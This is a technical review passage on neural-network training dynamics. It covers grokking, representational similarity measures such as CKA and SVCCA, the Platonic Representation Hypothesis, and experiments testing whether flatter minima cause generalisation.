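Catapulting is modeled on grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers return to 0 after 96. The transformers had two layers and about 400,000 weights. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about the numbers' size or order.

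In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the 9,312 entries in the division table and answered nearly all of those correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps. Power and colleagues saw very little generalisation to the other half before step 100,000, and accuracy on it approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. At their usual batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes over the training data.

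This run would have looked like a failure at their usual budget of 100,000 steps. However, they had turned off weight decay, which most of their other experiments used, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise with weight decay as with most other changes they tried.

The delay also depended on how much data the network had. On the rearrangement task, when the training set covered 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply that time by five to eight. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose more closely together. For some operations, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks did not generalise within the budget even when they trained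 on 95% of the table.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks and removed it from arithmetic-like ones. They attribute the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low over a wide range of large weights, but test loss is low only in a narrower range, so a network can fit its data long before its weights reach that range. On this account, the delay results from how researchers set up training, and a better setup could avoid it.

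Power and colleagues also trained many networks on the rearrangement task and stopped when about half had generalised. Sharpness, measured by the worst-case rise in loss, had a rank correlation of −0.80 with accuracy on unseen examples, so flatter networks tended to generalise better. This preliminary result comes from one task and doesn't show that flatness caused the generalisation. Testing that would require experiments that alter flatness directly.

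### The general circuit grows before accuracy jumps

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out which algorithm a network learns when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The network learned to represent numbers as angles on a circle and add them by rotation.

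If each unit is a turn of 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees, then 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees. Their sum is 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of 7. This is correct, because 100 + 20 = 120, which is 7 modulo 113.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c using cos(angle of a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. If the correct answer is 7, one slow rotation would give 7 a score of 1 and 8 a score of 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. The network instead uses five faster rotations, in which adding 1 turns the angle 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 and 8 scores about −2.

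Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. When they removed the corresponding directions from the network's final activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 one would get by giving every answer equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. They could therefore follow the general circuit, the part of the network that carries out the rotation algorithm, by measuring the loss at earlier points with only the key frequencies or with everything else:

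| Passes over the training data | Training loss | Test loss | Loss with only key frequencies | Training loss without key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, the ordinary loss curves show almost no change, yet the network relies more and more on the general circuit to answer the training examples. If training stopped after 9,000 passes, the network would fail on new pairs even though it already had most of the necessary circuit. This is strong evidence that a general representation can develop while the loss curve stays level.

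Test performance improves late because the memorised solution still affects the outputs. Weight decay shrinks both solutions, but the general circuit needs less total weight to fit the data, so the network eventually loses the memorised one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues with developing this explanation in 2023 and using it to predict a reverse effect, called ungrokking. A network that has generalised can return to memorisation if training continues on a much smaller dataset, because storing a few examples takes less weight than the general circuit.

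*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three periods in networks learning group operations other than modular addition. But Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and with enough data their training and test losses fell together, with no long delay.

### Does the network leave one basin for another?

According to Branwen, grokking happens when regularisation makes the memorising region too narrow to hold the network, which then wanders or jumps out and eventually reaches the general algorithm. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, a post on an online forum, argues that Nanda and colleagues' results contradict this account. If the general circuit grows while the network is still mostly memorising, then training develops both algorithms at once, rather than leaving the weights in one basin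 until they reach a path to another.

In the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, the loss looked level when the weights had barely moved along the shallow direction. If, by analogy, the steep direction stood for memorisation and the shallow one for the general circuit, the network would seem to have finished learning while the general circuit kept improving, and that improvement would not need to be sudden.

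The post also claims that the general circuit starts forming almost immediately. This goes further than Nanda and colleagues, who report that the network does not use the key frequencies during the first 1,400 passes. The objection depends only on the circuit growing before test loss drops, which they observed.

One commenter replies that the disagreement depends on what counts as a basin. If all points in a basin must implement exactly the same algorithm, every new piece of circuitry puts the network in a different basin, and a network that mixes memorisation and rotation is in neither the memorisation basin nor the rotation basin. Gradual growth is then consistent with movement through many basins, but describing training this way is less informative, because any meaningful change to the network counts as an escape.

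The objection is a bigger problem for catapulting than for the claim that training stops too early. Nanda and colleagues trained their network for a long time with weight decay, computing each gradient from the full training set at a fixed learning rate. It generalised without minibatch noise or cyclical learning rates. Jumps may still matter in other settings, since Thilak and colleagues argued in 2022 that an instability in the optimiser, which they call the slingshot mechanism, can produce grokking without explicit regularisation.

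### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that a network can give the right output for every input and still have a poor internal representation. They call a representation fractured if the network computes one concept separately in several places, and entangled if changing one behaviour also disturbs unrelated ones.

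Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of making a neural network that draws a given image. The first was Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each image by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour, and the site randomly altered the chosen networks to create the next set. The second was gradient descent, which they used to train new networks to copy three of the Picbreeder images: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The new networks had the same layers as a standardised version of the originals, but started from random weights and trained for 100,000 steps.

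The outputs were almost identical, but the hidden neurons behaved very differently. Plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel produces an image that shows what the neuron contributes. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

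Kumar and colleagues saw the same kind of disorder when they used networks with only rectifier units, and when they changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time. But the comparison relies mainly on visual judgement of three images. The evolved networks also came from the small share of Picbreeder images that people found interesting enough to keep.

The experiment does not show that the trained networks needed more training. Their training data covered every pixel at the chosen resolution, and they reproduced the whole image, so the defect appears when someone changes the weights rather than when the network receives a new input. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters most. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry. Gradient descent learned the two sides of the skull separately,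 and combining them afterwards might be difficult or impossible. If so, more training might not help much.

It is much less certain that this applies to large models. A language model learns from many examples of the same concept, which could push it towards a shared representation. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest training one network on many skulls to test it. Their behavioural evidence from large models is also limited. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. In April 2025, GPT-4o correctly replaced selected numbers in a list but not selected words in a sentence. The researchers tried each of these GPT-3 and GPT-4o prompts only three times, and a later model's success would not show whether its representation had improved.

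Later work on small networks suggests that changing the training objective can help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and rewarded the first network for making this easy. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this encourages regular representations. Combined with weight decay, the method trained a transformer to do division modulo 97 in about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone, not counting the work of training the second network. Two of the researchers had also worked on the fractured representation paper, so independent replication would be valuable.

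*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested what happens when networks that draw evolved images learn new ones. Adding unused capacity made them forget more of what they had learned, on every task. This is some evidence against Branwen's expectation that extremely large networks will find better representations, although adding spare capacity to a finished network is not the same as training a large one from the start.

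### How developers choose a training budget

In 2020, developers had a strong economic reason to stop early. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recommended training very large models and stopping well before convergence, by which they meant the point where the loss levels off. They described the loss of a model with N weights after S steps as

L = (N_c/N)^0.076 + (S_c/S)^0.76

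where N_c and S_c are constants. The first term is the loss the model would approach with unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping after S steps. If the batch size is fixed, computation grows with N × S. The formula then gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation when the second term is about a tenth of the first, so the best run stops about 10% above the loss the same model would eventually reach.

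Halving that extra loss would take 2.5 times as many steps and lower the total loss by about 4.5%. Using the same extra computation for a model 2.5 times as large would lower the total loss by about 6%. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that with ten times the computation, developers should use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that weights and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation means about 3.2 times as much of each. For models of that period, this meant roughly 20 tokens per weight. Their model Chinchilla (70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion training tokens) outperformed Gopher (280 billion weights, 300 billion tokens) with a similar amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan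 and colleagues' learning-rate schedules, which didn't match the length of shorter runs and made those runs look worse than necessary.

Developers now train many smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model costs less to run after training. The code model that Wilam studied in 2026 received about 1,300 tokens per weight, more than any of Zhou and colleagues' runs. Such training no longer follows the advice to stop well short of convergence, but that doesn't show whether the extra tokens produce more general representations.

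These long runs also repeat their data far less than grokking experiments do. Language models are usually trained on most of their text once or a few times, while Nanda and colleagues' network was trained for thousands of passes over fewer than 4,000 examples. A run can therefore use many tokens per weight and still give the network little chance to move from memorising a fixed dataset to a general solution.

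Branwen's proposal would use about 100,000 weights for every word of training text, reversing the usual ratio. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so if each word counts as one token, a single pass over 100 million words with 10 trillion weights would take 6 × 10²¹ operations. The computation used to train Chinchilla would be enough for about 100 passes. Training for 14,000 passes, as in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, would take about 140 times as much computation as Chinchilla did, so the proposal is far more practical if high learning rates reach the general solution much faster than ordinary grokking does.

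## The case that representations settle within a normal training run

The opposing view is that a network's main internal structure forms early and the rest of training only refines it. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), small transformers learned to solve geometry problems about cities. Their representations stopped changing after about 15% of training, while the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. Supporters add that separately trained networks often end up with similar representations, which would be surprising if each run had stopped at an arbitrary point before its representations settled.

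### Centred kernel alignment

To measure settling, researchers run the same inputs through several checkpoints and compare the activations with those of the last one. Comparing neuron by neuron would be misleading, because a network can move the same information to different neurons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoids the problem. Its most common form is

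CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) explains that this calculation amounts to listing how similar every pair of inputs is in each network's activations, then comparing the two lists.

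Suppose two networks have two neurons each and process four photographs:

| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat, indoors | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| White cat, outdoors | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Black dog, outdoors | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| White dog, indoors | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In both networks the first neuron separates cats from dogs. The second neuron separates black from white in network 1, and indoors from outdoors in network 2. Multiplying the first columns of the two networks entry by entry and adding the results gives 4. Every other pairing across the networks gives 0, so the numerator is 4² = 16. Within each network, each neuron gives 4 with itself and 0 with the other, so both terms in the denominator are √(4² + 4²) = √32. CKA is therefore 16/32 = 0.5, which is sensible for two networks that share one of their two features.

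Swapping two of a network's neurons, rotating its activations, or multiplying them all by the same number does not change its CKA score. Wilam found that different neurons kept taking over the same pieces of grammar, but the same checkpoints could still have a high CKA with one another.

The score can also miss real changes. If the cat-dog neurons respond five times as strongly, with 5 and −5 instead of 1 and −1, CKA rises to 0.998 (10,000/10,016), even though the second features are as unrelated as before. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA generally gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more. A general circuit that starts weak could therefore grow for a long time with little effect on the score.

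CKA also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA gave stable results with 10,000 images, but one that emphasises small differences between inputs needed 30,000. More images of the same kind would not show how two checkpoints differ on unusual inputs. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) also warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. This is less of a problem when comparing the same layer at different points in training.

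### Early layers settle first

An older method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, gave the first detailed picture of how representations settle. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *SVCCA*. The method keeps enough directions in each set of activations to explain 99% of the variation, then pairs directions from the two sets so that they correlate as strongly as possible. The score is the average correlation. In the photograph example, the score is 0.5 whether the cat-dog neurons produce 1 or 5, because the method gives equal weight to every direction it keeps.

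Raghu and colleagues trained two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers near the input generally settled first. They then tried stopping updates to these layers partway through training. In a ten-layer network, for example, their schedule would freeze the third layer after 30% of training. Freezing layers this way saved computation and improved test accuracy.

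The freezing experiment is better evidence than the similarity scores because it changes training instead of only observing it. If the lower layers had needed the rest of training to become more general, freezing them should have hurt performance. But the experiment covers only small image networks, and the upper layers could still adjust to the frozen layers' outputs.

The similarity scores are less reliable. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer architecture but different starting weights, then matched each layer in one network to the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA. In transformers, all the measures they tried worked reasonably well.

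### Settling in language models

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) used CKA to study Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They compared five models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at points throughout their 143,000 training steps. They measured the output of each layer's attention part, which moves information between tokens, and of its MLP part, which processes each token separately.

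After 20% of training, the largest model's average similarity to its final state was 0.8 for the MLP parts and 0.7 for attention. In the two smallest models, the average was around 0.5. Early layers settled first in every model, and the larger models were ahead mainly because more of their later layers had settled too.

Scores of 0.7 and 0.8 leave room for substantial change in the remaining 80% of training. Because the last checkpoint is the reference, the score always reaches 1 at the end, even if the representation is still changing when training stops. The curve is evidence of settling if it rises early and then stays level, but not if it climbs steadily to 1. A run twice as long might also have produced a different reference.

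The smallest models don't clearly support either side. Many of their layers approached their final state only near the end of training, as one would expect if training were too short. But small models' performance tends to get worse late in training, so more steps might not help them.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be the share of available independent directions that a layer's weights use. Attention layers that used a larger share tended to settle earlier, with a correlation between 0.73 and 1.00 depending on the model. For MLP layers, the correlation was 0.63 in the smallest model and only 0.11 in the largest. The researchers say these correlations don't establish a cause, and that the results may not carry over to other models or datasets.

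### Could a falling learning rate explain it?

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which makes the weights move less whether or not they are near a minimum. In the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, a learning rate of 0.01 shrinks w2 by 1% at each step. If w2 starts at 1, it falls to 0.37 after 100 steps and would reach 0.13 after another 100. If the learning rate drops to 0.001 after the first 100 steps, w2 falls only to 0.33 over the next 100. It looks nearly settled because it is moving so slowly, but it is still 0.33 away from the minimum at 0.

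The falling learning rate better explains why representations change little late in a run than why they settle early. Under a common cosine schedule, the learning rate after 20% of training is still about 90% of its peak. The decay would therefore explain little of the similarity that the largest Pythia model had reached by then, though it could explain why the model changed slowly afterwards. Diehl Martinez and colleagues used existing checkpoints, so they could not vary the schedule. One could test the explanation by continuing several copies of a checkpoint at different learning rates, including a constant one, and comparing how far their representations move.

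### Stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in internal structure without choosing a particular representation in advance. They tracked the local learning coefficient, which is lower when the landscape is more degenerate, and split training wherever its curve levelled off or changed direction. Hoogland and colleagues then examined what had changed in each stage. Their language model had about 3 million weights and two attention layers, with no MLP layers:

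| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases and the use of word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | To attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | To continue patterns from earlier in the text |
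| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

In the fourth stage, the model finished forming an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace". Its parts had begun to connect during the second stage, before the researchers could measure any effect on the model's outputs.

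All the major changes that Hoogland and colleagues identified happened in the first third of training. The other two thirds accounted for less than 8% of the total fall in loss. This is what we would expect if representations settle early, but the researchers note that their measures could have missed other developments and that other models may develop differently.

They also trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It learned to do this within 40,000 of its 500,000 steps. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it got better on typical inputs and worse on unusually large ones. Its structure had not settled at step 40,000, but the later changes made it more specialised to its training data.

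### Do separate runs agree?

Whether training runs take the same route depends on the task and the training setup. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 networks per task, each with different random starting weights and data order. They summarised each network's weights with 14 statistics and used a model of hidden stages to group similar points in training.

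All 40 image networks trained on CIFAR-100 passed through the same stages in the same order. The 40 transformers learning addition modulo 113 took different routes. Two generalised after an average of 1,810 passes over the data, 34 after 2,950 and four after 5,450. If training stopped at 4,000 passes, most of these transformers would have generalised, but a few would not.

The network's design also contributed to the difference. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalisation and the connections that let information skip layers, the image networks also split into a faster group, which took 3,530 steps to train on average, and a slower group, which took 7,260. Ordinary image networks may therefore settle predictably in part because designers have spent years making them easy to train.

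*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much language models trained with different seeds disagreed about the probability of the next token. After a brief initial phase in which the models gave similar, nearly uniform predictions, agreement rose sharply, fell sharply, and then rose slowly again. Agreement recovered faster in larger models and never fully recovered in smaller ones. It was stronger for frequent words and for function words such as "the" than for rarer words that carry more of the meaning.

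These results only partly support the view that representations settle early. Larger models come to agree, but some of that agreement develops slowly and late in training. The study compares the models' predictions, so it doesn't show whether their representations are similar.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when the models have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. One reason they suggested is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ.

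The evidence was that similarity scores rose with capability. But more capable models are usually larger, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that greater width or depth alone can raise the scores.

If two networks with p neurons each produce pure noise on n inputs, their CKA is about p/(n + p), so it rises with width. With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.01 for 10 neurons, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.9 for 9,000. The wider networks have no more in common than the narrow ones, but there are too few inputs to show this. This effect could also inflate CKA for the larger Pythia models, though only slightly if the number of tokens was far greater than the width.

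Gröger and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the data. Most of the apparent similarity in overall structure between models then disappears, but their neighbours still match, even between image models and text models. If photographs of a beach and a harbour are close together in an image model, their captions tend to be close together in a text model, though the distances don't match.

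This supports a narrower hypothesis, that models converge on which things are similar but not on a common geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures in this comparison differed both in scale (local or global) and in what they compared (relationships or distances). The paper therefore tests both kinds of agreement at both scales.

Another objection is that the hypothesis is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that under a loose standard, representations will almost always match on a limited set of inputs. For example, with three inputs and three neurons, a linear transformation can turn almost any set of activations into any other. Requiring identical distances between activations is too strict, because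 networks with different widths and training objectives will rarely have them. Even with a well-chosen standard, the result only applies to the inputs compared.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the reported alignment may come from spurious correlations, which increase in number as models grow. It recommends also looking at what a representation lets a model do.

### Similar structure without the same use

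Language models encode numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* found such patterns in every model it examined, including older word embeddings. To test whether the patterns were useful, the researchers trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division, for instance by 10, from its representation. They scored the probes from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy).

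A transformer trained on 10 billion tokens scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance after training on the same data, even though its representation had a stronger repeating pattern. The two networks had converged on the repeating pattern but not on the information that a simple probe could extract.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network places each number at r + B·m, where m is the quotient and r the remainder when the number is divided by 2. If B is 0, every even number is at 0 and every odd number at 1, so a single threshold separates them. If B is 1, the numbers 1 and 2 both land at 1, and 3 and 4 both land at 2, so no threshold can separate odd from even. The repeating pattern remains in both cases, because the average position of the odd numbers is still 1 higher than that of the even numbers.

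The source of the pattern also weakens the case for a shared understanding. Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping each number's overall frequency, preserved the pattern but reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. The pattern can therefore come from how often numbers appear in text, even if the model has learned nothing about their mathematical properties.

Models trained directly on addition learned consistent representations only when the task required them to compute remainders. With numbers of up to nine digits, the model had to process blocks of three digits and work out each block of the answer modulo 1,000. The optimisers Muon and AdamW led to the same repeating patterns and nearly perfect probes. With three-digit addition, each number was a single token, so the model did not need to use remainders, and its representations varied with the optimiser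 and the random seed.

### A shared map that new cities do not join

Park's city experiment tests both agreement and generality. The transformers were trained on identification codes for 5,075 real cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Although the training data included no map, a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of the trained models.

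When Park trained each model on one task, the representations differed considerably, sometimes even between runs on the same task. Models trained on two or three tasks had much more similar representations, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the middle and later layers, even between models with no task in common. This supports the idea that learning more tasks leaves fewer workable representations, though all the models had the same architecture. The single-task models were also accurate, except those trained on one particular task that could not be learned alone, so models could perform well without having similar representations.

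Park then took a model trained on all seven tasks and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean. If the model used one general map, learning about the new cities through one task should have helped with the others. Further training on angles helped with every task, but training on distances helped only with distances. Combining distances with a second task often gave worse results than training on the better of the two tasks alone.

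The probes suggest this happened because the model stored the new cities somewhere other than its existing map. After further training that included distances, the errors in the new cities' coordinates were nearly ten times as large as after training on other tasks. When Park included these invented cities from the start of training, the model placed them as accurately as the real ones, so their location in the ocean did not cause the errors. The original map had settled and was useful for the cities the model already knew, but later training did not reliably extend it to new ones.

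## Whether making a network flatter makes it generalise

Experiments that change flatness directly suggest that flattening a network can make it generalise sooner when something else, usually weight decay, is already making it generalise. In the same tests, flattening alone was not enough to make networks generalise. Whether networks need flatness to generalise remains open, because the best-known evidence that they do comes from an experiment that also changed their weights and confidence.

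Correlations alone cannot show whether flatness causes generalisation. In ordinary training, accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data rise together, while the size of the weights and the network's confidence also change. If sharpness falls during such a run, any of these changes could be the cause. In grokking, the network fits its training data early and generalises much later, so researchers can see which of the two events flatness accompanies. They can also make the network flatter or sharper during the gap and see whether generalisation comes sooner, later or not at all.

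### Necessary, sufficient or faster

The claim that flatness causes generalisation can mean three things, and each needs a different test:

- Flatness is necessary if no network generalises without it. A single sharp network that generalises well would refute this.
- Flatness is sufficient if every flat network that fits its training data generalises. A single flat network that has only memorised would refute this.
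- Flatness speeds up generalisation if networks that would generalise anyway do so sooner when someone makes them flatter. Testing this requires matched runs with and without the flattening.

The first two claims also need a threshold for what counts as flat, since almost any network is flat compared with some other network. The third claim can be true even if the first two are false.

### Rewarding networks for being sharp

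Han, Adilova and colleagues argue in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (NeurIPS 2025) that flatness is necessary for generalisation. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with half of the examples held out. During training they tracked relative flatness in the last layer, which combines curvature with weight size and is higher for sharper minima. They also tracked neural collapse, in which the activations for all examples of a class cluster around one point.

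Collapse began while the network was still memorising. Relative flatness stayed high throughout memorisation and dropped sharply around the time accuracy on held-out examples began to rise. So in this run, fitting the training data did not by itself lower relative flatness. But the timing doesn't show which change caused the other, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

Another measure moves the opposite way. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, updated a network with two minibatches in both orders and measured how far apart the results were. Without curvature, the order would make no difference. In networks that grokked, the difference grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation at the usual learning rate. This is only a rough guide to curvature, because two minibatches with identical losses would give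 a difference of zero however steep the landscape. Increasing the difference artificially had no effect on generalisation.

To test causes, Han and colleagues changed what the network was trying to minimise:

new loss = cross-entropy loss − β × measured property

Here β sets the strength of the reward for a high value. The first experiment used the collapse measure, which is high when classes are poorly clustered. With β = 0.001, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 stopped clustering its classes tightly, yet its accuracy and relative flatness hardly changed. Collapse was therefore unnecessary for generalisation in this network.

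They then rewarded sharpness during training and removed the reward partway through. Besides CIFAR-10, they used ImageNet-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SST-5 (sentences from film reviews in five sentiment classes). TinyBERT and DistilGPT2 are small pretrained language models.

| Network and data | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with reward | Reward removed at epoch | Sharpness with reward | Highest possible value |
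|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 200 | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% | 150 | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% | 150 | above 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% | 150 | above 600 | 720 |

The accuracies are for held-out data. The last column follows from limits that Han and colleagues placed on the weights and activations. With the reward, every network still fitted nearly all its training data. After the researchers removed the reward, held-out accuracy rose to about the normal level, while measured sharpness fell to 1.91 on CIFAR-10 and 313 on ImageNet-100. The delays lasted 150 to 200 epochs (passes over the training data) because that was when the researchers chose to remove the reward.

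Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation, but do not claim that it is sufficient. The theory they rely on, by Petzka and colleagues, also requires the training examples to represent the data well in feature space. In the grokking runs, how well they did so improved only as generalisation began. Han and colleagues also note that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation, which they attribute to SGD already favouring flat solutions.

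### Why the delays do not establish necessity

When Han and colleagues removed the reward on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, then lowered it gradually, and added weight decay. They made similar changes in the other experiments. Weight decay often causes grokking by itself, so the recovery doesn't isolate the effect of letting the network become flat.

Their additional CIFAR-10 runs also weaken the case, because the networks came close to normal accuracy without becoming flat by this measure. Accuracy was slightly below 78% with a reward a tenth as strong (β = 0.001) and about 75% with a tighter limit on the weights. Measured sharpness was high in both cases.

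In the test of collapse, the result depended on the strength of the reward. With β = 0.001, preventing collapse did no harm. With β = 0.01, training became unstable, and held-out accuracy stayed below 60% even though training accuracy ended near 100%. Han and colleagues treat the second result as a failure of training, not as evidence that collapse is necessary. But the main flatness experiment also used β = 0.01, and a weaker flatness reward did little harm. The two rewards have different scales, so the same β does not make them equally strong. Still, the comparison shows that poor accuracy under a strong reward is only weak evidence that collapse or flatness is necessary.

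The measured sharpness also depends heavily on confidence. Because exact relative flatness is slow to compute, Han and colleagues used an upper bound on it:

B = ‖W‖² × (1 − sum of squared class probabilities) × ‖φ‖²

W is the last layer's weights and φ is the activations entering that layer. The middle term is 0 when the network assigns all the probability to one class. With ten classes, it peaks at 0.9, when they all have equal probability. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ‖φ‖ was fixed at 1 and ‖W‖ was capped at 50, so B could be at most 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250.

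The reported value of 2,210 is 98% of that maximum, which suggests that the network assigned only low probabilities to its answers. If the probabilities were distributed the same way for every image, with the remainder split evenly among the other classes, the most likely class got only about 22%. The reward used softened probabilities, and if the reported value did too, the unsoftened figure would be about 42%. An ordinary network that has fitted its training data usually gives its most likely class a probability close to 100%.

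The reward was also large compared with the loss. At β = 0.01 it could reach 22.5, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. The reward therefore pushed the network strongly towards remaining uncertain, which could have harmed its features regardless of any effect from curvature.

### The same predictions with different sharpness

Opazo (2026) identifies another problem with B in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. A classifier has one row of last-layer weights per class. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the class scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. Exact relative flatness also stays the same, but B changes.

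In a two-class example, the activation entering the last layer is 1 and each class has one weight:

| Weights | Class scores | Probabilities | Exact relative flatness | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 11 and 9 | 11 and 9 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.42 | 42.4 |

All three classifiers make the same prediction, and adding a large enough number to both weights can make B arbitrarily large. The middle row reflects common practice, since statisticians often set one class's weights to zero as a reference. Opazo proves that this convention doubles B on average compared with weights centred on zero.

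Rewarding B can also push identical classifiers in opposite directions. B increases when the weights get larger and when the network becomes less certain. With weights of 1 and −1, the first effect is stronger, so a small training step that raises B widens the gap between the scores and makes the classifier more confident. With weights of 2 and 0, the second effect is stronger, so the step narrows the gap. With weights of 11 and 9, the step narrows it about 145 times as strongly as with 2 and 0. The result of an experiment that rewards B therefore depends on which weights are used to represent the classifier.

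Opazo tested this on 45 pairs of trained networks, including transformers for modular addition and multiplication, smaller networks for subtraction, and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions, but Opazo had shifted the last layer of one so that its B was 100 times as large. Each network then took one training step with a reward for B.

After that one step, the two models in each of the 45 pairs made different predictions. In the subtraction networks, they disagreed on 15% to 21% of answers. In five full CIFAR-10 networks, the largest difference in any class probability was between 0.99 and 1. Opazo then repeated the step with a corrected version of B, which subtracts the average row from every row before measuring the weights. With this version, the differences in the image networks stayed below 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error.

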